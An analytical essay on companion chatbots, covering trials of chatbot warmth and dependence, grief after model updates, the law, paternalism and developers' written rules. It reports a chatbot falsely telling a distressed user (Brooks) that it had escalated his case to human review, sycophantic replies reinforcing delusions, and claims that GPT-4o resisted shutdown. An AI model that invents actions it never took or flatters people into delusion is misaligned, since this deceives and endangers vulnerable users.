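| Reliance on the model between sessions | 2.7 higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 higher |
| Depression, anxiety and general wellbeing | No clear difference |
| Loneliness and social connection | No clear difference |

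Because participants were assigned to versions at random, the warmth caused these differences. As the novelty wore off, the warmer versions' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, particularly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", which also happens in addiction. They sorted participants by whether each had risen or fallen, and found that 23.0% wanted the model more while liking it less. They call this a sign of dependency forming. The figure is easy to misread, because a quarter of participants would fall into this group by chance if the two trends were independent and each was equally likely to rise or fall.

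For every 23 people who got a warmer version of the model instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern of wanting without liking, a difference of roughly four percentage points. When the conversations were also personal, it was about one more for every 11 people. So warmth does seem to push some people towards this pattern, but most of those who showed it would probably have done so with a colder model too.

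A month of conversations with a warm chatbot did not measurably improve or harm people's health. The lack of harm counts against the more alarming claims about companion chatbots, but the extra attachment brought no detectable benefit beyond a slightly better mood just after each conversation. People who discussed personal matters ended with worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, though the difference was very small (0.06 standard deviations).

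Neither trial randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues had a second group of 1,506 people who talked to the model only once, but they did not assign people to the two groups at random. Neither trial can therefore show whether a month with a chatbot is better than a month without one.

### Grief after an update

Researchers cannot ethically take away someone's chatbot companion of three years to study the effects, but companies have taken such companions away. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study by Julian De Freitas and others of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 and the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Many users wrote that their chatbot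 was gone or had become someone else.

Among the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Given the timing, the updates almost certainly caused the outcry. It is less clear how many people the updates harmed, because upset users post more than contented ones, and users who write "depressed" may not be clinically depressed.

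De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but he thinks it also exposes them to harm from what the company behind the AI does. On this view, much of the risk comes from the company's conduct, and users' feelings don't need correcting.

### The case for doubt

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The review found that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

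Psychologists who study attachment usually mean more than fondness. A child attached to her mother seeks her out when frightened, explores more confidently when she is near, and protests when she leaves. Missing a chatbot is one of these signs and does not establish the others. Addiction normally requires persisting despite serious harm, and *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (2026) points out that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Some users describe themselves as addicted, and *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts their accounts into escapist role-play, imitation companionship and endless questioning. But people also call themselves addicted to crosswords, so using the word is weak evidence of addiction.

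Much of the research cannot separate causes from effects. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 22 empirical studies and judged that only six offered even moderately strong evidence. Most measured everything at one time. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) draws a causal conclusion from this kind of finding. It describes a study in which the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, and concludes that confiding in a machine makes people worse off. But people may confide in AI more because they are already unhappy or have few friends to talk to.

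There is also evidence that companion chatbots can help. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, a review on a wellbeing app's website, reports that a short session with one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Moen also describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months, in which lonelier people turned to chatbots more and people who used them more became lonelier. Such a study is better evidence than a single survey because it shows what came first, but it still doesn't establish a cause. An illness, for example, could keep someone at home, leading her to use chatbots more in spring and feel lonely by autumn.

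I think the sceptics are right to doubt the diagnosis of addiction, but that this matters less for ethics than it might seem. A landlord has to give tenants notice because moving is disruptive, whether or not the tenants have a disorder. Companies' duties to chatbot users rest on the power that comes from being needed, so doubts about addiction don't undermine them. There is good evidence that some people find losing a chatbot very painful.

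### Four values for judging a relationship

Manzini and colleagues derive their account from what makes relationships between people appropriate. They propose four values:

- *Benefit.* A relationship need not always do someone good, but if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits there is a case against it.
- *Flourishing.* The relationship should leave room for a person to grow over the long term. A companion that never disagrees may be pleasant every evening and still fail this.
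- *Autonomy.* The person should be able to make free and informed decisions, including the decision to leave.
- *Care.* Whoever has more power should pay attention to the other's needs and try to meet them.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows why benefit and flourishing need separate tests. The warmer models lifted people's mood after a conversation, which is a benefit, but a month of these conversations did not measurably improve people's lives.

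One objection is that these standards are for people, and a chatbot cannot care about anyone. Manzini and colleagues accept that an assistant can only simulate care, but argue that every such relationship includes the developer, who can care for users in the practical sense of finding out what they need and acting on it. They also concede that some people want a chatbot because it is unlike a human. A man who can't bear to be a burden may prefer a listener with no needs of its own, and a standard that required reciprocity would deprive him of it. This is a good reason to treat the four values as a minimum and let people decide what else they want from the relationship.

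### Not cultivating dependence for profit

Developers' first and least controversial duty is not to design assistants to create emotional dependence. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* (2025) describes apps that unlock new abilities when people use them more often, and characters that seem to need the user to check on them every day. Manipulative farewells serve the same purpose. Manzini and colleagues hold that developers have this duty, and that they should test for dependence even when they do not intend it.

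Testing matters because dependence can grow out of ordinary product development. A developer might try five personalities and keep the one people like best on the first day, which is when warmth had its largest lead in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderately warm version, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that level of warmth. A developer that tested for a month would see the appeal fade and the sadness grow. It should also ask users whether they have tried to cut down, because a satisfaction score does not measure this.

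A company can fairly reply that every good product makes people want to come back, as a novelist does by ending a chapter on a cliffhanger. The duty should allow features that make staying enjoyable and forbid those that work by making it painful to leave. Many features do some of both. Memory makes conversations better but also makes it harder to switch to a competitor, and a company can make switching easier by letting users take their stored memories with them.

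### Supporting other relationships

If a user has other people to turn to, the company has less power over her, and she has more support if the chatbot changes. The clearest part of the company's duty is to keep the chatbot from undermining those relationships. The chatbot should not tell her that her friends don't understand her as well as it does, or act hurt when she goes out. If she wants, it can also help her maintain them, for instance by rehearsing a difficult phone call with her.

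Constant reminders to see friends are a less promising idea. In the MIT trial, the text version of ChatGPT mentioned the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages, more often than the voice versions did, yet its users scored slightly higher on dependence. Other differences between the versions may have hidden some benefit, but there is no sign that the reminders solved the problem. Such reminders may also hurt someone who has just moved to a new town, knows nobody, and is already aware that friends are important.

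### Notice and a gradual exit

Manzini and colleagues hold that a company that has let people come to depend on its chatbot should take reasonable steps to limit the harm when it ends the service. They do not ask companies to run a chatbot forever. They compare this duty to those of doctors and therapists, but do not claim that exactly the same rules apply. A therapist who retires, for example, tells her clients in advance, spends some sessions on the ending and helps them find another therapist.

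For a chatbot, this would mean announcing an end date, closing the product to new users, letting existing users keep their conversations, and offering the replacement alongside the old version for a while so they can get used to it. A large personality change calls for similar treatment, since users may experience it as losing their companion.

People also seem to want the chance to say goodbye. At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Those participants had reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who left without a farewell, averaging 66 points against 36. After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. This should worry a developer that plans to make a chatbot colder before withdrawing it, to make the parting easier. However,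 the cold models in the trial had been cold from the start, and sudden coldness from a warm companion might be even worse.

### Would a duty of continuity keep harmful products running?

Suppose a chatbot flatters people into delusions, and the company wants to shut it down tonight. A duty to give three months' notice would prolong the harm, and the most attached users may be the most at risk. A company could also cite its users' grief as a reason to keep running a product that earns it money.

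Whether a company should give notice before shutting down a harmful chatbot depends on how much harm the chatbot does and how much the notice helps. In a hypothetical case, a sudden shutdown would cause a mental health crisis for 100 users, and three months' notice would reduce this to 40, preventing 60 crises. If the chatbot itself causes 10 crises a month, keeping it open for those three months would cause 30, so giving notice is still better. If it causes more than 20 a month, the company should close it at once. A real company would have only rough estimates of these numbers, but its duty to give notice ends when staying open would cause more harm than the notice prevents.

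The company could also protect people without closing at once. It could turn away new users and switch off the most dangerous features on the first day, which would lower the monthly toll. It could stop charging during the notice period, so that it had no financial reason to exaggerate its users' distress. Even when it has to shut the product down overnight, it can explain why and offer support afterwards. The company's duty is to its users, so it has to keep the product running only for as long as that helps them.

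Replika's 2023 update is a harder case. The company removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors, and adult subscribers outside Italy lost it too. The authority had complained that Replika had no means of checking users' ages. Because the company had neglected this earlier, it could not reliably have cut off minors immediately while giving adults some warning, which would have been the more careful approach. Part of the duty therefore applies long before a company withdraws a feature or closes, when it decides what it needs to know about its users and how much money to set aside in case it has to close.

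### What the companion-chatbot laws require

Laws on companion chatbots have so far dealt mostly with suicide, children and disclosure. New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The table shows the American laws as enacted and the Chinese rules as drafted, which may change.

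| | New York | California | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that it is an AI | At the start and every three hours, for everyone | If a reasonable person might think it human, and every three hours for users known to be minors | At first use, at a new login and when a user shows signs of excessive dependence |
| Prompts to take a break | None | Every three hours, for users known to be minors | After two hours of continuous use |
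| Users at risk of suicide | Provider must have a protocol for detecting risk and referring users to help | Provider must have and publish a protocol | A person must take over the conversation |
| Emotional dependence | No specific duty | No specific duty | Provider must assess it and intervene, and must not make it a design goal |
| Leaving a conversation | No rule | No rule | Provider must not obstruct it |
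| Ending the service | No rule | No rule | Provider must give notice or make a public statement |

New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations of the state's law, and people harmed by a violation of California's can sue for at least $1,000 each time. But neither law does much about dependence. Most dependent users already know the chatbot is not human, so reminding them does little, and a reminder every three hours would never reach a man who talks to his companion for forty minutes each night and cannot give up the habit. Neither law prohibits the plea in the leaving example. An earlier version of California's law, SB 243, would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique borrowed from slot machines, but legislators removed that provision.

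China's draft comes much closer to the duties that Manzini and colleagues describe. It would forbid providers from aiming to replace users' social relationships, and it is the only one of the three that covers the end of a service. But it also carries a risk that the American laws avoid, because companies would have to monitor users' feelings closely to assess how dependent each person is, then intervene without guidance on how to do so. A developer could comply by doing what the developer in the distancing example does, unless the rule also required it to tell users what it was changing and why.

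## When wellbeing or safety justifies steering users' emotions

China's draft rules would require companies to intervene when a user depends too heavily on a chatbot. Companies elsewhere already intervene by choice, and they can defend this as protecting the user's wellbeing or safety. Sometimes that is a good defence. If a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to die, and it calms her and persuades her to ring her brother, few people would object to its steering her feelings. It is much less clear that the defence works in the distancing example.

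Written out in full, the wellbeing rationale has four premises:

1. Without the intervention, the user is likely to suffer serious harm.
2. The intervention would make that harm much less likely or much milder, without doing comparable harm itself.
3. No less intrusive measure would work nearly as well.
4. Either the user's own values support the intervention, or her judgment is impaired, so that her present choices are a poor guide to what she values.

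If all four are true of a particular measure, the developer may use that measure to steer her feelings.

### How likely the harm is

Chatbots have contributed to some serious harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of 19 people who said that using a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, had harmed them psychologically. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports that the logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person. The researchers looked for 28 kinds of behaviour, such as a chatbot telling someone that he was an Einstein. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and the chatbots often reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs, particularly as users grew emotionally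 close to them.

All 19 people had already reported harm, so the study cannot show how likely harm is. The 70% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often chatbots flatter people who come to no harm. The evidence supports roughly what Moore told Harrison Dupré, that chatbots seem to "encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. That is enough to justify training chatbots not to endorse delusions, which developers can do for everyone without deciding who is at risk.

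A developer that wants to treat some users differently has to find them first. Suppose it has a million users and 0.15% of them are affected, the share that OpenAI estimated for heightened attachment. Its detector flags 90% of affected users (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity). These accuracy figures are hypothetical.

| | Affected users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
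| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 |
| Flagged | 1,350 | 49,925 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 948,575 |

The detector wrongly flags about 37 people for each affected user it finds. A flagged user therefore has only a 2.6% chance of being affected, so the first premise is false for almost everyone the developer would act on. With ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025, the same rates would produce about 40 million false alarms.

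Acting on a flag can still be right if the action is mild enough. An intervention does more good than harm only if the total benefit to the 1,350 affected users is greater than the total harm to the 49,925 flagged by mistake, so it has to help each affected user at least 37 times as much as it hurts each of the others. Showing a helpline number easily meets this condition, because it takes only a few seconds from people who don't need it and could save a life. It is hard to believe that months of unexplained coldness would meet it.

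The developer could reduce false alarms by putting a few questions to everyone it had flagged. If this second check was as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, 1,215 affected users and about 2,500 others would still be flagged, or about two false alarms for each correct one. The mistakes would probably be related, though. A novelist drafting a suicide note for a character could set off both checks, and so could someone who writes effusively about everything. These people would also set off the detector again the next week, so its errors would keep affecting the same group.

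### Whether the intervention helps, and whether something milder would do

The second premise is most plausible in an emergency, since there is some evidence that newer models recognise a crisis better than GPT-4o did. The evidence that making a chatbot colder helps attached users is poor. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, colder versions of a model slightly reduced reliance but had no clear effect on users' mental health or loneliness. A developer might therefore reduce users' attachment without making them better off.

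OpenAI has since made emotional reliance part of the standard safety tests for its new models, as it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. Tests before release can show whether a model's replies encourage reliance. But the wellbeing rationale depends on how those replies affect users' lives, and the tests cannot show whether a user who gets the more careful replies is sleeping better or seeing more of her friends three months later.

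A milder measure may become sufficient as the technology improves. OpenAI first defended safety routing by saying that its reasoning models handled distress more reliably. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it trained its ordinary fast model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond to distress just as well, and began sending sensitive conversations there instead. Someone who had already chosen GPT-5 Instant no longer needed to be switched to another model when she wrote about her divorce, but people who had chosen GPT-4o were still switched. So the least intrusive measure available in September may have been needlessly intrusive for some users in October, and a company that relies on the third premise has to keep checking that it holds.

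Secrecy makes any measure more intrusive, so it needs its own justification. The developer in the distancing example could have offered the man a less affectionate setting, or shortened the replies and told him. Telling him would have made the plan fail only if it relied on deceiving him into believing that the chatbot had lost interest in him.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Under the fourth premise, a developer has two possible justifications. If a user has said that she wants to spend less time with her chatbot, her own values support a reminder. If she hasn't, the developer has to argue that her judgment is impaired.

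John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that an adult's own good does not entitle anyone to force him to do something. But Mill thought a bystander could pull back a man about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, if there is no time to warn him, since the man wants to cross the river and does not want to fall in. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn the man and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

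The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows interference with a person's dangerous choice only if the choice is not substantially voluntary, for example because of ignorance or mental illness, or if temporary interference is needed to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also allows interference with choices that are informed and voluntary. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind.

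Gerald Dworkin defended a limited form of hard paternalism in a 1972 essay. He argued that rational people would agree in advance to some restrictions as insurance against their own weaknesses, especially for decisions that are dangerous and hard to undo. He put the burden of proof on the authorities and required them to choose a measure that leaves people free whenever one exists, even if it costs more. Dworkin was writing about legislation. Although a chatbot company cannot fine or imprison anyone, its users cannot vote it out, which is a reason to hold it to at least the same standard.

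A suicidal user is usually the easiest case. Suicidal crises often pass, and a person in one may well be in the state Mill described. Soft paternalism therefore supports interrupting her without her consent, and also lets the chatbot try to learn how much danger she is in. But it doesn't justify intervening in every conversation about death. A terminally ill woman who has thought about assisted dying for a year and wants to talk it through may be thinking more clearly than most people.

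Suppose a man believes he has discovered a flaw that threatens the whole internet and is about to quit his job to warn governments. He is like the man crossing Mill's unsafe bridge, because he would not resign if he knew the truth. Telling him the truth hardly counts as interference, and if the chatbot helped to convince him, the company is also correcting its own mistake. But this only justifies addressing the delusion. He may be sensible about his marriage and his money, and his error about the internet gives the company no reason to manage his other relationships.

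Soft paternalism justifies much less intervention when a developer is worried about a contented adult who is attached to his chatbot. Suppose he knows that it is software, does his job, pays his bills and would rather talk to it than go to the pub. The developer can tell him anything relevant that he doesn't know, but doing more against his wishes would be hard paternalism. Dworkin's argument also fits his case poorly, because attachment grows slowly and leaves plenty of time for a warning.

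A developer might reply that the user's attachment impairs his judgment. Attachment can do that, and people may not notice when it does. But if attachment alone were enough to show impairment, no attached adult could ever voluntarily choose to stay attached, and overriding that choice would be hard paternalism even if the developer called it soft. The developer needs further evidence, such as repeated failed attempts to cut down. If the user has made such attempts, he evidently wants to cut down, and the developer can openly offer to help.

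### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec both include rules about users' wellbeing. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

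| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about her having other support. | A section added in October 2025 discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. |
| Paternalism | Claude should care about a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". | The model can point out what a user might later regret, but should leave the decision to her. |
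| Engagement | Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives. | The October 2026 version warns against optimising for immediate approval. The October 2025 version forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. |

The main difference is what the model may do with a guess about someone's considered wishes. Askell and Carlsmith treat reliance as good if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be quite happy never to learn how to write it, and then there is nothing wrong with her relying on Claude. But Claude should act differently if it can reasonably infer that the dependence is not in her interest. This rule gives Claude a good deal of discretion.

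OpenAI is more wary of such inferences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants risks paternalism or worse. For example, if a user wants to send an angry email, the model can tell her that she may regret it and help her think again, but it should not act as if she had already changed her mind just because it predicts she will. By this standard, a model that believes the man in the distancing example will one day be glad to be less attached has a reason to raise the subject with him, but not permission to act as though he had agreed. OpenAI's rule is better for emotional influence because people are often wrong about what is good for someone else, and a model that states its prediction lets the user correct it.

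OpenAI's rule is stricter on reliance, however. OpenAI placed the October 2025 section at the root level, where users and developers cannot override it, so even an adult who asks for a chatbot that encourages him to rely on it cannot get one. The rule limits what the model will say, but he can still rely on it.

Mowshowitz complains that the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed its instructions to be kind and to love humanity, which it had classed as guidance on style. OpenAI kept the value called care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as paying attention to people's circumstances, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. A conscientious accountant shows this kind of care. It may be sensible to ask this of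 software, but many attached users believe they are getting more.

Anthropic's rules have a different weakness. Businesses that build products on Claude can give it instructions, and one of the constitution's examples is an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics even if a user asks. Askell and Carlsmith think the potential for harm is low enough that Claude should simply follow it. That is reasonable for an airline's help desk, but a business could give the same instruction in a product where people are likely to arrive upset. The constitution's guidance on wellbeing would then give those users little beyond the protections that no business can remove.

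Written rules also do not guarantee how a model behaves, as both companies admit. In March 2026, OpenAI announced in its release notes an update to make GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". These resemble the curiosity messages that kept people in companion apps. OpenAI deserves some credit for correcting the pattern publicly, but it developed while the Model Spec was already in force.

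### Liability, cost and reputation

OpenAI also openly wants to protect itself. Its *Model Spec* (2025) gives three goals for the company's models, and the third is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". Lawsuits made that goal more pressing in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the attorneys general of eight more states sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states.

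A company in this position has a strong reason to make its chatbot more cautious, even if nobody there cares about users. That motive does not defeat a sound argument for caution, because if the four premises are true of an intervention, they are true whatever the company's reasons. A restaurant that scrubs its kitchen only because it fears the health inspector still has a clean kitchen. One purpose of lawsuits is to give companies a selfish reason to do what they ought to do anyway.

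The company's motive matters because outsiders usually cannot check the premises themselves. The company has the conversations, test results and complaints, so the public depends on its account of them, and that account is less reliable when it serves the company's interests.

Liability also pushes companies to err toward intervening too much. If a user dies after a long conversation, the family can sue and use the transcript as evidence. A lonely man whose chatbot turns cold will probably just close the app. In the screening example, the company could owe heavy damages for any of the 150 affected users it misses and almost nothing for the 49,925 it wrongly flags. Suppose it could raise the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 95% by lowering its specificity from 95% to 90%. It would find 75 more affected users and wrongly flag another 49,925 people, or about 666 for each extra user found.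 A company that worried only about being sued would probably accept this tradeoff. Whether users should accept it depends, again, on what happens to the people it flags.

A company that sells advertising in its companion app has a financial reason to overlook users' dependence on the app, so its reports that they are fine deserve no extra trust.

Askell and Carlsmith suggest that if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this did not serve the person, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. This is speculative, but it raises a useful question about any safety measure. Would a company with nothing to fear from the courts still adopt it? If not, the company is protecting itself. That can be legitimate, as when a bar refuses to serve a drunk customer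 because it might lose its licence. But the bar should give that reason, because claiming to act purely out of concern for the customer would deceive him.

The third premise, that nothing milder would work, can easily come to mean that nothing milder would work as cheaply. Having trained people answer distressed users, for example, is expensive. Dworkin's requirement forbids governments to reject a milder measure because of its cost. Requiring a company to spend any amount to avoid a small intrusion would be too strict, but a company that rejects a milder measure because of its price should say so and let others judge whether the price was too high.

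### Reassurance without action

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analysed their conversations, which total more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. After nearly a month, Brooks realised that the chatbot had been encouraging a delusion and told it that someone needed to report this to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now" and that OpenAI would take the matter seriously.

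Brooks was sceptical and asked whether this was true. ChatGPT insisted that it had triggered a critical alert manually, and that his distress had also triggered one automatically. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

ChatGPT had made all of this up. It could not send a conversation for human review or see whether an automatic system had flagged one. OpenAI confirmed this to Adler.

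The reply was well suited to comforting a frightened man because it told him that his report mattered and that someone was dealing with it. A hospital receptionist gives the same kind of comfort if she tells a patient that the doctor is on the way when she hasn't called one. The patient stops looking for help because he thinks it is coming. Brooks kept asking questions and then wrote to OpenAI himself, but a more trusting person might have waited. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

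All of this could have happened without anyone at OpenAI intending it, because a model can imitate how a helpful employee responds to a complaint without being able to do what the employee would do next. But the developer knows which tools the model has and can test whether it describes them truthfully. Adler recommends giving the model an accurate list of its features and checking its answers against that list. In August 2026, OpenAI's release notes announced a new section of the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", though the notes did not link it to this case.

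OpenAI's support team didn't help Brooks either. He described severe psychological effects and offered the full transcripts. He received an automated message, then instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. When he objected that he was reporting psychological harm, he got a general explanation of why chatbots make mistakes and advice to give bad replies a thumbs down. His third attempt got a similar response. Adler sympathises with OpenAI over the number of messages it receives and the cost of answering them properly. But the company had told users that it cared about their safety, and when Brooks reported a serious failure, he saw no action from its chatbot or its staff.

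Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Checking the chatbot's messages is a promising approach because a company can block replies that feed delusions without having to decide which users are unwell. The tools will still make mistakes, but after a false alarm a healthy person would get a slightly more careful answer instead of being treated as a patient.

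### What a defensible intervention requires

A developer that believes its chatbot is too affectionate with some users could start with a randomised trial of a less effusive version. It could decide beforehand which results would count as success, and follow people long enough to see whether their lives improve. It should publish the results even if the new version helps nobody. In an emergency, a developer has to act on weaker evidence, such as clinicians' advice, but it can still check afterwards whether the chatbot's replies led people to get help.

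The measure should be proportionate to the harm and to the developer's confidence that this particular user is at risk. A flag that is right 2.6% of the time justifies a kind question. If the user answers that she hasn't slept for a week and can't stop talking to the chatbot, the developer knows much more and can suggest more. The developer should also end the measure when the reason for it no longer applies.

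The distancing example most clearly fails the requirement that the developer be open about the change. Public announcements help. OpenAI's release notes record changes of tone, such as one in January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default, and in the 2025 Model Spec the company promised more transparency whenever it significantly adapted how its models behave. According to Mowshowitz, the section containing this promise did not change in October 2026. But a man cannot learn from a public notice about a rule that the rule has been applied to him. To pass the disclosure test, the developer has to be willing to tell him so through the chatbot or the app, at the time or, if someone's life is in danger, soon afterwards.

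He also needs an effective way to object. If a tenth of the people wrongly flagged in the screening example appealed, the developer would receive about 5,000 appeals per million users, which would take about 830 hours to review at ten minutes each. Brooks's experience suggests what happens when a company has not planned for this. The cheapest solution is to let users reverse most measures themselves and have trained staff handle appeals against the few they cannot reverse, such as responses to an immediate danger to life.

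Finally, someone outside the company should be able to check its claims. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which advises on what healthy use of AI looks like, and a network of physicians who help evaluate how its models behave. Their advice may well improve the product, but it isn't an audit, and OpenAI set up the council itself. Independent reviewers would need access to the data, including the detector's error rates, and the freedom to publish their findings without the company's permission. They should look especially closely at cases where the company flagged people by mistake, because those people are unlikely to sue and may never learn why their chatbot changed.

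## The language of alignment applied to people

In April 2025, while an update was making ChatGPT flatter its users, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler complained to Fortune (2025) about a model "that so clearly has different goals than they want for it". People usually talk about alignment this way. When a model behaves in a way its developer didn't intend, they place the fault in the model and expect the developer to correct it.

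Some people now apply the language of alignment to users. Researchers propose aligning humans with AI, some commentators treat users' attachment to AI systems as a sign that something is misaligned, and some users complain that companies are aligning them. These are different claims, and only some raise a moral problem.

### How people use the phrase

In *Position* (2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Shen, Knearem and colleagues argue that researchers should add "aligning humans with AI" to the familiar goal of aligning AI with humans. An earlier version, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), reviewed more than 400 papers and described this added goal as supporting people in "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to" AI. Someone who learns that chatbots invent references and starts checking them has become better aligned in this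 sense. In a proposal for a later workshop, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025), Shen and others describe a process in which people and AI adapt to each other.

Commentators on GPT-4o have used harsher language. In *abramdemski's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, the AI researcher Abram Demski passes on an acquaintance's view that GPT-4o "is eating people". The post describes the model's return in August 2025 as a real-life case of an AI resisting shutdown, with "brainwashed minions" getting it back online. Keeman and Keeman mention a researcher who warned more calmly that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a cross-cultural study of reactions to the switch to GPT-5, adds that companies may keep old models running to avoid a backlash, even ones with known safety weaknesses.

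Demski's description could mean that GPT-4o pursued its own survival across many conversations, or that people liked a flattering model and protested when they lost it. The second explanation is enough to account for the protests. The model may still have contributed to them, since a chatbot that supports whatever its user wants will also help her write a petition to save it. Developers have good reason to worry about this, because a faulty model that people love is hard to withdraw, whether or not it is trying to survive. But that doesn't show that any particular protester was brainwashed. A person can oppose a withdrawal because the model was useful to her and the replacement is worse. In Wu's study of the campaign, the most common specific demand was for OpenAI to explain its decisions, which is a reasonable request from a customer.

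*The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models like GPT-4o "aren't misaligned with their training" and blames the people who chose what to reward. Its claim that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on engagement and retention is doubtful. OpenAI has acknowledged only a reward based on users' ratings and, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT*, denies having tuned the model for engagement. But the essay's main point still holds, because OpenAI also chose to reward ratings. If users' attachment is a symptom of bad training, the developer should start by correcting the training.

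Users' complaint that companies are aligning them is easier to document than the phrase itself. The #keep4o community called the withdrawal of GPT-4o a "calculated breach of trust". The Decoder describes users who had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 but received replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", sometimes after they had vented about work or described a fight in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Some asked why ChatGPT had a model selector if OpenAI could override it. The label was an improvement on the unmarked switches of September 2025, but users still could not refuse the switch.

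### What the word carries over from machines

A developer decides what its model should be like, and the model has no say. People sometimes set targets for other adults too. A driving examiner does so to protect other road users, and a hospital can require its nurses to learn a new records system because they accepted the job. A chatbot company can likewise forbid its customers to use the product for harassment. It has no comparable authority over how fond they become of the product, so it needs their agreement to any target it has for their feelings.

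Developers also retrain models without asking them, and AI safety researchers want models to accept this. They call a model corrigible if it does not resist when people modify it or shut it down. Corrigibility is sensible for a machine whose values may be faulty in ways nobody can yet detect. Applied to people, the same standard would make every objection evidence that the objector needs correcting. An adult who refuses a change, cancels her subscription, signs a petition or sues is exercising her rights against the developer. Emergencies can justify acting without her consent, but only briefly.

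The word's third implication is that success is measured by behaviour. Suppose a developer makes its chatbot less warm towards 100 users it considers too attached, and 60 of them stop sending affectionate messages. By that measure, the policy worked for 60 people. But perhaps 15 of them now see more of their friends, 25 have moved to a companion app, and 20 feel the same as before but no longer say so. The developer has helped 15 people at most, and it could have found this out by asking them. Behaviour is a better measure when it is what matters, as when a developer wants people to check a chatbot's medical advice before acting on it.

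### Replacing "align" with a plainer word

"Align" describes a result but not the method of achieving it. Suppose a manager says, "We need to align the users who are too attached to the old model." Replacing "align" with a more specific verb shows what the manager might be proposing, and each replacement raises a different moral question.

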